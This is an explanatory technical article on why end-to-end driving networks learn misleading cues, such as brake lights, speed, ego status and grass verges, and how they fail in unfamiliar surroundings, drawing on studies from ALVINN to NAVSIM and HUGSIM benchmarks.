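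## Why do driving networks learn the wrong cues?

Behaviour cloning rewards any cue that predicts the expert's action, even one that the action produces. Such a cue works on recorded drives but can fail when the network drives, because the cue then depends on the network's own actions. In simulators, this has led to cars that stop and never start again. Open-loop tests and short simulations often miss the problem because the cue still works in them. In *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026), a planner that received no images of the current traffic scored 91.1 out of 100 on the NAVSIM benchmark, compared with 93.7 for the version with cameras.

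### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, while the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training error, but only the one with the covered dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on.

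An example with invented numbers shows why a network would learn to rely on the brake light instead of the pedestrian. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes for a pedestrian for 100 consecutive frames. The light comes on one frame after the braking starts and goes off one frame after it ends. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong in only 2 frames, while a pedestrian detector that is right 99% of the time is wrong in 10. On the road, however, the light stays off until the car brakes, so a network that follows the rule never brakes.

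The earlier formula for a feature's weight leads to the same conclusion, because the weight depends on how well the feature predicts the target, not on whether the feature causes it. For example, a queue of cars predicts a red light without causing it, which may be why a "car ahead" unit in GTRS influences that planner's traffic-light score.

Testing the network on new recordings doesn't reveal the mistake, because the light follows the driver's braking in those too. An intervention, such as switching the light on by hand, would reveal it, because the network would brake while a human driver would carry on as before.

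*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. It also gives another name for the mistake, the "latching problem", because the network latches on to traces of the car's recent actions.

### When more input makes driving worse

De Haan and colleagues trained networks on two simple control tasks and three Atari games, with and without information about the expert's previous action. In the games, this information appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. But when they acted for themselves, those that received the previous action performed worse or needed many more demonstrations to do equally well. In Pong, the network given the number had the lower prediction error but still got the lower score.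 Since the researchers added only this cue, it must have caused the difference.

De Haan and colleagues reprinted driving results that Wang and colleagues had obtained in the video game GTA V. Adding the car's past positions to the input improved predictions on held-out recordings, but the average number of interventions rose from 1.30 to 2.94 and collisions from 3.38 to 6.49. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. The results fit that explanation, but the collision figures varied a lot (±2.55 without past positions and ±5.72 with them). Nobody changed the past positions while keeping the images fixed, so the results don't show directly that the network relied on those positions in the wrong way.

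As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose searching for the inputs that cause the expert's actions. For the Atari games, they first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. They then trained one network on random subsets of these numbers, with the rest set to zero, and let it play with different subsets to see which earned the highest reward. Thirty numbers have over a billion subsets, so the method estimates each number's contribution separately instead of trying every combination. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number displayed on the screen.

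This works only if the compressed numbers separate causes from irrelevant cues. When De Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed up the inputs of one control task, the results got worse. The network also has to act on bad subsets before the search can reject them, which is harmless in Pong but dangerous on a road. They tested the remedy only in simple artificial settings.

### Cars that stop and never start again

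A speedometer can mislead a network in the same way as the brake light. CILRS, the network that Codevilla and colleagues introduced in 2019, receives a camera image, a route command and the car's speed. Suppose the expert waits at a red light for 30 seconds while the simulator records ten frames a second. In almost all of these 300 frames, the speed is zero and the expert doesn't accelerate. A network can learn from them not to accelerate when the speed is zero, and it then can't restart the car after a stop.

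Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They counted a failed test drive as an example if the car had stood still with no throttle for at least the last 8 seconds. They found that the problem became more common with more training data. They attribute this to the extra hours of driving, which mostly repeat the same few situations and so make the misleading correlation more dominant.

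The table gives the share of drives on empty roads that ran out of time, which includes cars that stopped for good.

| Test conditions | 10 hours of training data | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Training town, new weather | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| New town, familiar weather | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town, new weather | 4.0% | 42.0% |

The share rose sharply in the last row but fell in the new town with familiar weather, so more data doesn't always make the problem worse. Chance may also play a part. Of two CILRS networks that differed only in their random seed, one crashed more often and the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. Still, averages over four training runs also showed the inertia problem growing with more data in networks without pretraining.

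To reduce the problem, Codevilla and colleagues added a second output that predicts the car's speed from the image. The image encoder then has to detect visible signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free road or a traffic light. In the new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. The network still receives the measured speed, so it can still use the shortcut, and some cars continued to get stuck.

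### Copying the previous action

Removing the speed input doesn't solve the problem if the network receives several frames, because it can work out the car's motion by comparing them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) also uses a traffic light as its example. The expert brakes in every frame while the light is red and accelerates in every frame once it turns green. A network that repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes, but if it drives the car itself, it never pulls away.

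Wen and colleagues tested for such copying in six simulated robot tasks, none of which involved driving. They trained an imitator network for each task on pairs of consecutive observations. They then trained a small second network to predict the next action from the previous nine, once for the expert and once for the imitator. The imitator's actions were easier to predict in all six tasks. In the humanoid task, the prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the imitator. Imitators with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward.

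This fits the copying explanation, but failure itself could be part of the reason the actions are predictable. One simulated robot never began to move, and a robot that stands still has predictable actions whatever the reason. The published pictures of failing robots give more specific evidence. They show a walking robot that fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent.

A network that receives only the current frame, as PilotNet did, can't copy in this way. Several earlier teams had found that single-frame networks drove best, even though networks with more frames predicted held-out demonstrations better. But a single frame doesn't show how fast the car in front is moving, which is information the network needs.

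Wen and colleagues tried to remove only the harmful part. They added an adversary, a network that receives the encoder's features and the correct current action and tries to guess the previous action. Training rewards the encoder when the adversary fails:

encoder's loss = error in the predicted action + λ × information passed on − α × adversary's error

Suppose the car was braking a moment ago and should now accelerate. From the current action alone, the adversary would predict that the car had been accelerating before. If it correctly predicts braking, that information came from the features, and training pushes the encoder to remove it. When the car should continue braking, the adversary would predict braking from the current action anyway, so training does little to make the encoder remove anything.

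If the adversary didn't receive the current action as an input, the encoder would have to remove all information related to the previous action, including most of what it needs to predict the current one. Wen and colleagues report significant improvements in the robot tasks, but their encoder was a small fully connected network, so these tests don't measure how well the method works on camera images of traffic.

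### Ego status on nuScenes

Ego status also reflects the expert's recent actions. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and has begun to brake at 1 m/s². If it keeps braking at that rate, it covers 25.5 metres in the next three seconds. A planner given only the speed would predict 30 metres, but one also given the acceleration can predict 25.5 without detecting what the driver is braking for.

This matters on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives on which researchers compare planned paths with the human driver's. In 2023, the planner AD-MLP scored competitively without a camera, using ego status and the car's past path. Li and colleagues' Ego-MLP (2024) didn't need the past path either. The table shows figures from *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026). UniAD is a well-known end-to-end planner, and the textbook planner is a hand-written program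 that uses the objects and road areas UniAD detects.

| Planner | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 0.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no camera | 0.35 m | 0.37% |
| Textbook planner with UniAD's detections | 0.43 m | 0.14% |

Ego-MLP had the smallest distance error even though it had no information about other cars. The textbook planner was further from the human path but collided less often, so a small distance error doesn't necessarily mean safer driving.

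Ego-MLP's success shows that a planner can score well on nuScenes without cameras, but it doesn't show that UniAD ignores its cameras. Removing a planner's camera information tests more directly whether that planner relies on it. According to Guo and colleagues, Li and colleagues ran this test and found that the scores hardly changed, though those scores were also open-loop.

Look's closed-loop tests are more informative about UniAD itself. In a simulator that renders images from real drives, UniAD's learned planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the best textbook planner did so in 13. Both planners used the same detections, so in many of these scenarios UniAD had detected enough to avoid the car, but its planner didn't use that information. The test doesn't show which cue the planner relied on instead. The comparison uses the best of sixteen textbook planners, although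 nine of them had a higher overall driving score than UniAD's planner.

One remedy is to hide the misleading inputs during training. The planner PlanTF sometimes trains without parts of the ego status, and PLUTO without the car in front, so neither planner can rely completely on those inputs. The choice of test matters too. Routes on Bench2Drive start with a stationary car, so the initial ego status gives no information about the coming manoeuvre, and AD-MLP completed none of them.

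### Steering towards the target point

Some planners receive a target point, a location further along the route, instead of a command such as "left". Look lists relying on this point as another known shortcut, which Jaeger and colleagues described in 2023. The recorded path normally leads to the point, so a network can reduce its training error by aiming at it without detecting the lane. But on a bend, a straight line to the point may cross the verge or the oncoming lane.

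A target point is a legitimate input because it specifies where the car should go. Researchers could test whether a planner relies on it too much by moving the point a metre sideways while keeping the images fixed. If the planned path leaves the lane to follow the point, the point influences the path more than the road markings do.

### Replacing the cameras with memories

NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a car could handle by continuing at a constant speed, to make ego status less useful. A simple network given only ego status scores 66.4 on the first version, far below the best planners. Löwens and colleagues asked how much a planner could gain from knowing the place but not the current traffic.

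They modified DrivoR, a planner that turns its camera images into 64 tokens, proposes 64 paths and selects the one with the best predicted score. Their version, MemoryDrivoR, works as follows:

1. Run DrivoR's image encoder on the training drives and store the tokens with the position and heading of the car.
2. In a test scene, ignore the cameras and find up to ten stored views within 20 metres, each from a different drive.
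3. Add information about where each view was recorded relative to the car's current position.
4. Compress each view from 64 tokens to 8 and pass the results to the planner, together with the current ego status.

The researchers then fine-tuned the planner on these memories. Most of them came from drives several weeks before or after the test scene, so they could show that there was a crossing or that a junction was usually busy, but not that a pedestrian was crossing now. The compression also removed some information about road users from the old drives. When the researchers trained a decoder to find road users in the tokens, its average precision was 10.9% before compression and 7.9% after. For map features such as lane dividers, it hardly changed (49.7% and 49.1%).

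The table compares camera-based DrivoR, MemoryDrivoR, and a version of DrivoR that uses only ego status. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between benchmarks.

| Test | Cameras | Memories | Ego status only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIMv2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM, closed loop | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive, closed loop | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
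| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

On NAVSIMv1, memories closed about 88% of the performance gap between using ego status alone and using cameras. Much of this gain came from the road layout, since replacing the memories with a detailed map gave a score of 86.6. Memories may have done better than the map because they also contain hints about how busy a place usually is.

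MemoryDrivoR kept its collision score high by driving cautiously. It scored 98.3 on the at-fault collision part of NAVSIMv1, compared with 99.0 for the camera version, but made less progress. It sometimes stopped correctly at red lights it couldn't detect. Usually the human driver was already braking when the scene began, so the ego status contained the braking and the memory supplied the crossing ahead. Continuing the driver's manoeuvre is often sufficient over NAVSIM's four-second paths.

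This worked much less well on Bench2Drive, where drives last longer and start from a standstill. MemoryDrivoR completed 9.5% of the routes without infractions, compared with 30.5% for DrivoR. The gap was especially large in scenes with pedestrians and cyclists, where MemoryDrivoR had a driving score of 28.2 and DrivoR had 64.5. The researchers also adjusted MemoryDrivoR for this benchmark. Because it often kept the car stationary, they made it select paths by progress alone, which raised its overall score from 26.6 to 34.7.

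When RealEngine added road users to a scene, MemoryDrivoR did worse than the version with only ego status. Knowledge of the road may have encouraged it to drive on when the way was blocked. There were only 21 such tests, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A long closed-loop drive isn't always a hard test. On HUGSIM, driving with memories scored fairly close to driving with cameras, perhaps because the scenarios used only 12 routes, most of them straight. Löwens and colleagues therefore recommend tests that combine longer closed-loop drives with added road users who force the planner to react.

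### Does the camera-based planner ignore traffic too?

MemoryDrivoR's score shows that NAVSIM rewards planners little for reacting to current traffic. Watching the traffic can account for at most a few points of the difference between DrivoR and MemoryDrivoR. MemoryDrivoR is a separately trained planner with different inputs, so its score doesn't show that DrivoR ignores traffic when it has cameras. DrivoR's much better results on Bench2Drive and with added road users suggest that it does use the traffic it sees.

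DrivoR's training may teach it to respond too weakly to other cars for safe driving. If ego status and road layout already predict the right path in most training scenes, detecting another car reduces the training error only in the rest. Researchers could measure this by adding or removing a car in DrivoR's images while keeping the ego status fixed, then comparing the planned paths.

Löwens and colleagues also tested the camera-based planner, DrivoR, for another possible shortcut. Training and test drives often come from the same places, so DrivoR might have memorised them. The researchers retrained it without the Pittsburgh drives, about a fifth of the training data, and tested it only in Pittsburgh. It scored 42.7 on NAVSIMv2, compared with 39.0 for the version trained on every city. On Bench2Drive, leaving two towns out of training changed the driving score in those towns from 61.0 to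 61.2.

They conclude that memorised locations are unlikely to be the main reason for DrivoR's scores. That is reasonable for this planner, since its scores should have fallen if it relied on memorisation. But the score in Pittsburgh oddly rose by 3.7 points with less training data. If scores can change this much for other reasons, the test could miss a small effect of memorisation. The result also doesn't weaken the finding about NAVSIM, because a planner can detect the layout of an unfamiliar road with its cameras and still pay little attention to the traffic.

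### Auditing a planner one object at a time

CADET, the audit by Guo and colleagues, looks for shortcuts in a finished planner without retraining it. It sets the features of one detected road user to zero, runs the planning layers again and measures how much the path changes. Unlike Kim and Canny's filter for spurious attention blobs, it counts every change, whether or not the driving error rises. It divides each change by the largest one in the frame to get the object's influence. It then estimates whether the object could physically affect the car:

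plausibility = detection confidence × max(overlap with the car's path, urgency) × weight for the type of object

suspicion = influence × (1 − plausibility)

Urgency rises as the estimated time to a collision falls. CADET never flags an object with a plausibility of at least 0.6, and it flags any other object whose suspicion exceeds 0.5. For example, a parked van well away from the path might have an influence of 0.9 and a plausibility of 0.1. Its suspicion is 0.81, so CADET flags it. CADET does not flag a car directly ahead with an influence of 1 and a plausibility of 0.8.

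Guo and colleagues first tested CADET on an artificial planner with two built-in shortcuts. The planner braked for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards only in sunshine. CADET found 89% of the shortcuts, and 95% of the objects it flagged were real shortcuts. Flagging objects by influence alone found 92% of the shortcuts, but only 34% of the flagged objects were real shortcuts. This shows that the physical estimate helps when the correct answers are known and the shortcuts are simple.

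Guo and colleagues audited SparseDrive, a real planner for which there are no known answers, using 4,016 objects in 81 frames. The average relative path change was 0.046 for objects that could affect the car and 0.005 for those that could not, which is the 9.5-fold difference mentioned earlier. But the most influential object in each frame that could not affect the car had an average effect of 0.048, which they take as evidence of occasional severe shortcuts.

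That comparison may make the problem look worse than it is. There were roughly 40 implausible objects per frame, and the largest of 40 effects will usually be much larger than their average. A fairer comparison would be with the most influential plausible object in the same frame. CADET also rescales influence within each frame, so some object always has an influence of 1, even if removing it barely changes the path.

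The physical estimate can also be wrong. A queue in the next lane may be a good reason to slow down even if none of its cars will cross the planned path. CADET would treat a strong response to that queue as a shortcut.

Removing the flagged objects from SparseDrive's input increased its average distance from the human path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate from 0% to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues argue that such small changes show that open-loop scores reveal little about the cues a planner uses. Alternatively, the scores may have worsened because some of the flagged objects carried useful information. Their stability score improved only from 0.887 to 0.896, and on real frames it partly rewards the method for removing the same objects that the test removes. Closed-loop tests with and without the flagged objects would show whether removing them makes the car drive better.

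## What happens to the learned features in unfamiliar surroundings?

In 1991, Dean Pomerleau was riding in a Humvee steered by ALVINN when it swerved as it approached a bridge, and he grabbed the wheel to avoid a crash. The network had been steering by the grass beside the road, and the bridge had none, according to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a reprint of Davide Castelvecchi's 2016 article for *Nature*. Networks can fail like this in new surroundings because they keep using a cue that no longer shows where the road is. Planners from the 2020s also crash often in unfamiliar tests, but researchers have mostly measured only how well they drive, so the cause is rarely as clear as it was for ALVINN.

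### How Pomerleau found the cause

In his 1992 thesis, Pomerleau describes apparently the same swerve, but he places it on a four-lane divided highway, while the magazine mentions city streets. The network had learned from a two-mile stretch of this highway. It then drove about four miles by itself, swerving slightly when other vehicles appeared, until it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge.

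According to Scientific American, Pomerleau found the cause by testing the network's responses to many different images. His thesis gives two pieces of evidence. First, the network had large weights on the pixels in the upper corners that showed grass during training, and small weights on those in the centre and at the bottom. Second, he tested the network on 180 recorded highway images, 32 of which had a guardrail in place of the grass. The average steering error on those 32 images was more than twice as large as on the whole set.

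The weights show that the network could depend on the grass, and the guardrail images support this by showing that its steering got worse without it. Pomerleau recorded the guardrail images on the road rather than editing the guardrail into existing images, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. In the network's input, the grass was a dark triangle and the guardrail a bright one, so the same pixels now gave a misleading cue rather than no cue.

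### A worked example with two cues

A small calculation shows why a network would rely on the grass at all. Let s be the steering correction a car needs, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The network has two features, the lane edge and the grass verge. Each equals s plus its own independent noise, with a variance of 0.25. The network predicts

steering = a × edge + b × verge

Each feature has a variance of 1.25, and its covariance with s and with the other feature is 1. The squared error is therefore smallest when

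1.25a + b = 1

a + 1.25b = 1

The solution is a = b = 4/9. If the verge disappears and its feature falls to zero, the car steers on average only 4/9 as much as it needs to. A network trained on the lane edge alone would have a weight of 1/1.25, or 4/5, and the bridge would hardly affect its steering.

Training still favours the network that uses both cues, because its mean squared error on the training road is 0.11, compared with 0.20 for the network that uses only the lane edge. On the bridge, where there is no verge, the two-cue network's error rises to 0.36, and it performs worse than the lane-edge network.

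The same weights show what happens when a cue is missing, when something else looks like it, and when it looks different. The table leaves out the noise, which averages to zero.

| Situation | Edge reads | Verge reads | Average steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | s | s | 0.89s |
| Verge missing | s | 0 | 0.44s |
| Another object adds 1 to the verge reading | s | s + 1 | 0.89s + 0.44 |
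| Verge has the opposite contrast | s | −s | 0 |
| Both cues have the opposite contrast | −s | −s | −0.89s |

In the third row, a car that needs no correction (s = 0) turns anyway. In the last row, the car steers away from where it should go, so its error grows with every frame.

### Why a few bridges in the training data don't help much

Pomerleau considered training on a longer stretch of road but expected little benefit. Bridges are rare, so a network can keep its total error low by using the grass everywhere, even though it makes large errors on bridges.

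The two-cue example supports him. If the verge is missing and reads zero in a share p of the training frames, the best weights are

b = 0.25 / (0.5625 + p)

a = 1 − 1.25b

If bridges appear in 1% of the frames, the weight of the lane edge rises only from 0.444 to 0.454. If the verge is missing from 75% of the frames, the weight rises to 0.76, close to the 0.8 it reaches in a network trained only on frames without a verge. A network with hidden layers could do better than this weighted sum by learning to detect when the verge is missing and rely more on the edge in those frames, but it would need enough of them to learn from.

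Pomerleau first tried adding random noise to every pixel of the training images, a common way to stop a network from relying on peculiarities of its training data. The steering got worse on the whole test set and on the guardrail images. The noise obscured the thin lane lines but left the large patch of grass visible, so it pushed the network towards relying on the grass, the less reliable cue.

He then altered whole objects instead of single pixels. On three out of four presentations of a training image, his program did the following:

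1. Pick a point at random, usually near one of the upper corners.
2. If the point lies in an evenly coloured region about the size of a real object, such as the grass, give that region a new random brightness.
3. Otherwise, add a new patch, with a shape that roughly follows the weights of a randomly chosen hidden unit. This produces patches that point towards the horizon, as guardrails and passing cars do.

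The retrained network had only small weights in the upper corners and relied mainly on the line at the left edge of its lane. Its error on the guardrail images did not differ significantly from its error on the whole test set. In its best run, it crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles without help. The run ended when the road's width changed substantially.

This evidence is unusually complete because Pomerleau identified a cue, changed the training to make the cue unreliable, and found that both the weights and the driving changed as expected. The distances come from individual runs, so they don't show how far each network would drive on average.

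### Painted lines that resemble a kerb

Researchers have also tested cues that appear where they mean something else. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor and He (2019) made end-to-end networks drive off course in the CARLA simulator by painting black lines on the road. The lines look much like skid marks and would confuse few human drivers.

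*Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) extended this with a better search for harmful patterns. The program painted one or two lines, let the car drive through the scene, and added up the steering angles over every frame that showed the lines. A very high sum meant the lines pushed the car right, and a very low one meant they pushed it left. The sum is more useful for a search than a record of crashes because it also shows which harmless patterns came close to causing a crash. Each run took 20 to 40 seconds, so the program used earlier results to choose the next pattern.

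Right turns were by far the easiest to disrupt. Driving straight was harder to disrupt, but the improved search found patterns that worked there too. Some patterns made the car follow a path the researchers had chosen, such as turning left instead of right.

These are closed-loop results, and only the paint changed, so it must have caused the crashes. The results don't show how often ordinary skid marks would cause crashes, because the program searched for the worst patterns it could find.

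To explain the failures, Boloor and colleagues used deconvolution, which projects a network's activations back onto the image. The pictures suggest that the network processed the lines partly as a kerb or barrier of the kind common in left turns, and so steered sharply left. This would match the third row of the table, where another object adds to the verge reading.

The evidence for the kerb is weaker than the evidence for the crashes because it concerns only activation. The lines might activate the same units as a kerb without those units causing the turn. Researchers could test the explanation by suppressing these activations while the lines are in view and checking whether the car turns right again.

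### Snow, new towns and new weather

Snow can change how a cue looks without removing it. Pomerleau found that a network trained in sunny, cloudy or rainy weather could drive accurately in the other two. But a network trained either with or without snow could not drive in the other condition.

Pomerleau attributed this to how his program prepared the images. The program made bluer areas brighter, so a road was normally brighter than the grass or soil beside it, but darker than snow. Snow therefore reversed the contrast at both edges of the road, as in the last row of the table. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from how the images were prepared rather than from inspecting the network that failed. A direct test would be to invert the brightness of snowless images and see whether the network makes the same mistakes.

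Pomerleau trained a single network on images with and without snow, and it learned to handle both. In earlier experiments with artificial images, learning both contrasts had taken significantly longer, so he preferred to train separate networks and switch between them.

*Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (2025) reports a network that still tracks the centre of the lane in the CARLA simulator when snow hides the markings, so visible markings are not essential. However, if the training images included snow-covered roads, this result is not evidence that features learned on clear roads carry over to snow.

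Tests in new CARLA towns change many cues at once, including the buildings, the verges and the shape of the junctions. The combined effect of such changes can be larger than the sum of their separate effects. Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS on 100 hours of data and found that far more drives ran out of time when both the town and the weather were new than when only one was.

Redundant cues could produce this pattern. In the two-cue example, the car steers 4/9 as much as it needs to when one cue is missing, and not at all when both are. If a new town removed one cue and new weather another, either change alone might do little harm. This is a guess, since the study counted outcomes and didn't examine which features CILRS used. The encoder comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues also don't show which features the finished driving networks used in a new town.

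### Do saliency maps explain the robustness of neural circuit policies?

In 2020, Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and their colleagues presented a very small driving network in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*. Convolutional layers reduce the camera image to 32 features, and only 19 artificial neurons turn these into a steering command. These neurons and their sparse connections are modelled on biological nervous systems. Like Kim and Canny's network, the neurons carry information from one frame to the next.

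Synced (2020), a technology news site, reports that the network's steering errors on recorded drives were comparable to those of a convolutional network and two other recurrent networks, an LSTM and a CT-RNN. The whole network was 63 times smaller than the convolutional one, and its control part was 970 times sparser than the LSTM's and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN's. Its claimed advantages were therefore robustness and ease of interpretation, rather than accuracy under normal conditions.

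In MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, Hasani says that the network focuses on the kerbside and the horizon, which he calls "unique among artificial intelligence systems". Lechner says that it resisted disturbances added to the images, which became an "insurmountable problem" for the other networks. He attributes this resistance to the new model of the neuron.

The attention to the roadside is less unusual than Hasani suggests, because PilotNet's masks also highlighted road borders. It also doesn't guarantee safe driving. The grass verge ALVINN relied on marked the side of the road too, and would have looked like a sensible cue in a saliency map until the vehicle reached the bridge. A network that relies on kerbs could have the same problem on a road without them.

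Noise also tests a network differently from new surroundings, because it makes every cue harder to detect, while new surroundings can remove a cue such as the verge or give a painted line the meaning of a kerb. Pomerleau's experiment shows that the two kinds of robustness can conflict, since pixel noise pushed his network towards the large patch of grass and away from the lane lines. A network that copes well with noise may be using large, coarse features such as the horizon, whether or not these are reliable elsewhere.

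The team also measured how similar the saliency maps remained as the noise increased. A stable map is consistent with robustness but doesn't explain it, because stable features could produce both the map and the good steering. If the map comes only from the convolutional layers, as in VisualBackProp, it can't show what the 19 neurons contribute. A cleaner test would train each kind of control network on the same frozen convolutional layers. Their VisualBackProp maps would then be identical, and any difference in robustness would have to come from the control networks.

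A network's small size is not necessarily an advantage in itself. In the later overparametrisation study by Lechner and colleagues, larger networks did better in unfamiliar conditions.

Two papers on related networks changed the surroundings more directly, in a simple racing game. *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2025) altered the background's colour and texture but kept the shape of the track. It attributes the network's improved robustness to behaviour similar to a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes.

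This can explain resistance to flicker, but not to a new background colour that lasts for the whole drive. Take a filter that computes

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × input

If a disturbance alternates between +1 and −1, the filter's output soon alternates between about +0.05 and −0.05. If the disturbance stays at +1, the output rises to +1. The filter therefore wouldn't explain resistance to a permanent change of colour, but features that respond to the shape of the track might.

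*Neuronal Stochastic Attention Circuit (NSAC) for Probabilistic Representation Learning* (2026) combines a similar colour test (ten runs of ten trials each) with Grad-CAM maps of the regions that influence the actions. Comparing the maps for the same piece of track before and after the colour change could show whether the network still uses the same regions. Changing the colour of only the grass or only the track would then show which of the two matters.

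### Current planners in an unfamiliar simulator

HUGSIM tests planners on much more realistic changes. The simulator reconstructs real drives from four data sets, renders new camera images as the car moves, and inserts cars that were not in the recordings. Researchers have run several planners in it without retraining them, including UniAD, which was trained on only one of the four data sets, nuScenes.

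Look gives results for 436 scenarios in four tiers. The easy tier has no inserted cars, and most cars in the extreme tier steer straight at the planner's own car. The score is

driving score = 100 × share of route completed × average score per time step

The score per time step covers collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. A car that completes half the route with an average score of 0.8 gets 40 points. A run ends at the first collision, so a car that crashes early loses most of the possible points.

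| Planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 42.0 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| UniAD | 63.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 9.6 |
| DrivoR | 78.0 | 29.1 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| WA-JEPA | 79.8 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 13.6 |
| Best textbook planner, with UniAD's detections | 71.0 | 48.3 | 34.8 | 13.0 |

DrivoR scores 78.0 in the easy tier but only 29.1 in the medium one. Its ability to follow a road therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar surroundings much better than its ability to react to the inserted traffic. This fits the experiment in *Driving on Memory*, where leaving a city out of DrivoR's training did not lower its score in that city.

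But the table can't show how much of the drop is due to unfamiliarity, because the scenarios also get harder. The textbook planner has no learned planning features, and its score still drops from 71.0 to 13.0. Part of that drop may come from errors in UniAD's detections. A fairer measure would compare the same traffic situations on familiar and unfamiliar roads. The choice of roads does seem to matter, since UniAD's planner and the textbook planner both score low on scenes from KITTI-360, one of the four sources.

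Replacing UniAD's planner while keeping its detections helps identify which component caused some of the failures. UniAD hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, a textbook planner completed the route using the same detections, so Look attributes these crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the cause could be the detections, the planners or the situation.

In one scenario, a car is stopped 20 metres ahead. UniAD's planner keeps driving and hits it after four seconds, scoring 1. The textbook planner passes it on the left and scores 99. The learned feature still worked in the simulator, but UniAD's planner failed to respond to it properly, whereas at ALVINN's bridge the cue itself was missing.

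Look compared driving results without inspecting the planner's internal features, so the comparison doesn't show why UniAD's planner failed to respond. Unfamiliar images may have changed features that only the learned planner uses, or the planner may respond just as poorly to a stationary car on a familiar road. Repeating the scenario with the inserted car moved or removed, and recording which of the planner's internal features change, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

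Some systems score higher, but their scores are hard to compare. TerraTransfer++, which adapts to HUGSIM's rendered images, averages 54.7 over the four tiers, and DriveZero-Scale, trained with additional simulated data, averages 48.7. UniAD averages 32.0 in Look's test, but between 25.7 and 34.5 in different versions of the simulator. TerraTransfer++ also receives the end point of the recorded route as its goal, so its higher score can't be credited to adaptation alone.

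The FROST-Drive experiments also used Waymo scenes that include rare situations, but the tests were open-loop and compared path scores rather than learned features.

### Can a network's features warn that the surroundings are unfamiliar?

Nothing in a plain steering network makes it stop in a place it can't handle. PilotNet, for example, still produces a steering command in a forest, where its feature maps contain mostly noise.

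Pomerleau tried to use ALVINN's learned features to detect unfamiliar roads. The network has far fewer hidden units than pixels, so the units encode only the position and orientation of features that were common in training. They can't accurately encode an unusual image, such as one of a road with a different number of lanes. His method reconstructs the input image from the hidden units and compares it with the real one. A poor match suggests that the road is unfamiliar and the network's steering may be unreliable.

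Such a check should work best when the image as a whole looks different. It can raise a false alarm when only something irrelevant has changed, such as the buildings beside the road. It can also miss a dangerous change. If a painted line produces nearly the same activations as a familiar kerb, the reconstruction may show a kerb in place of the line, and the two can look much alike.

Internal features have not yet proved better than simpler warning signs for recent networks. Advani and colleagues found this for both the planner VAD and LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images.
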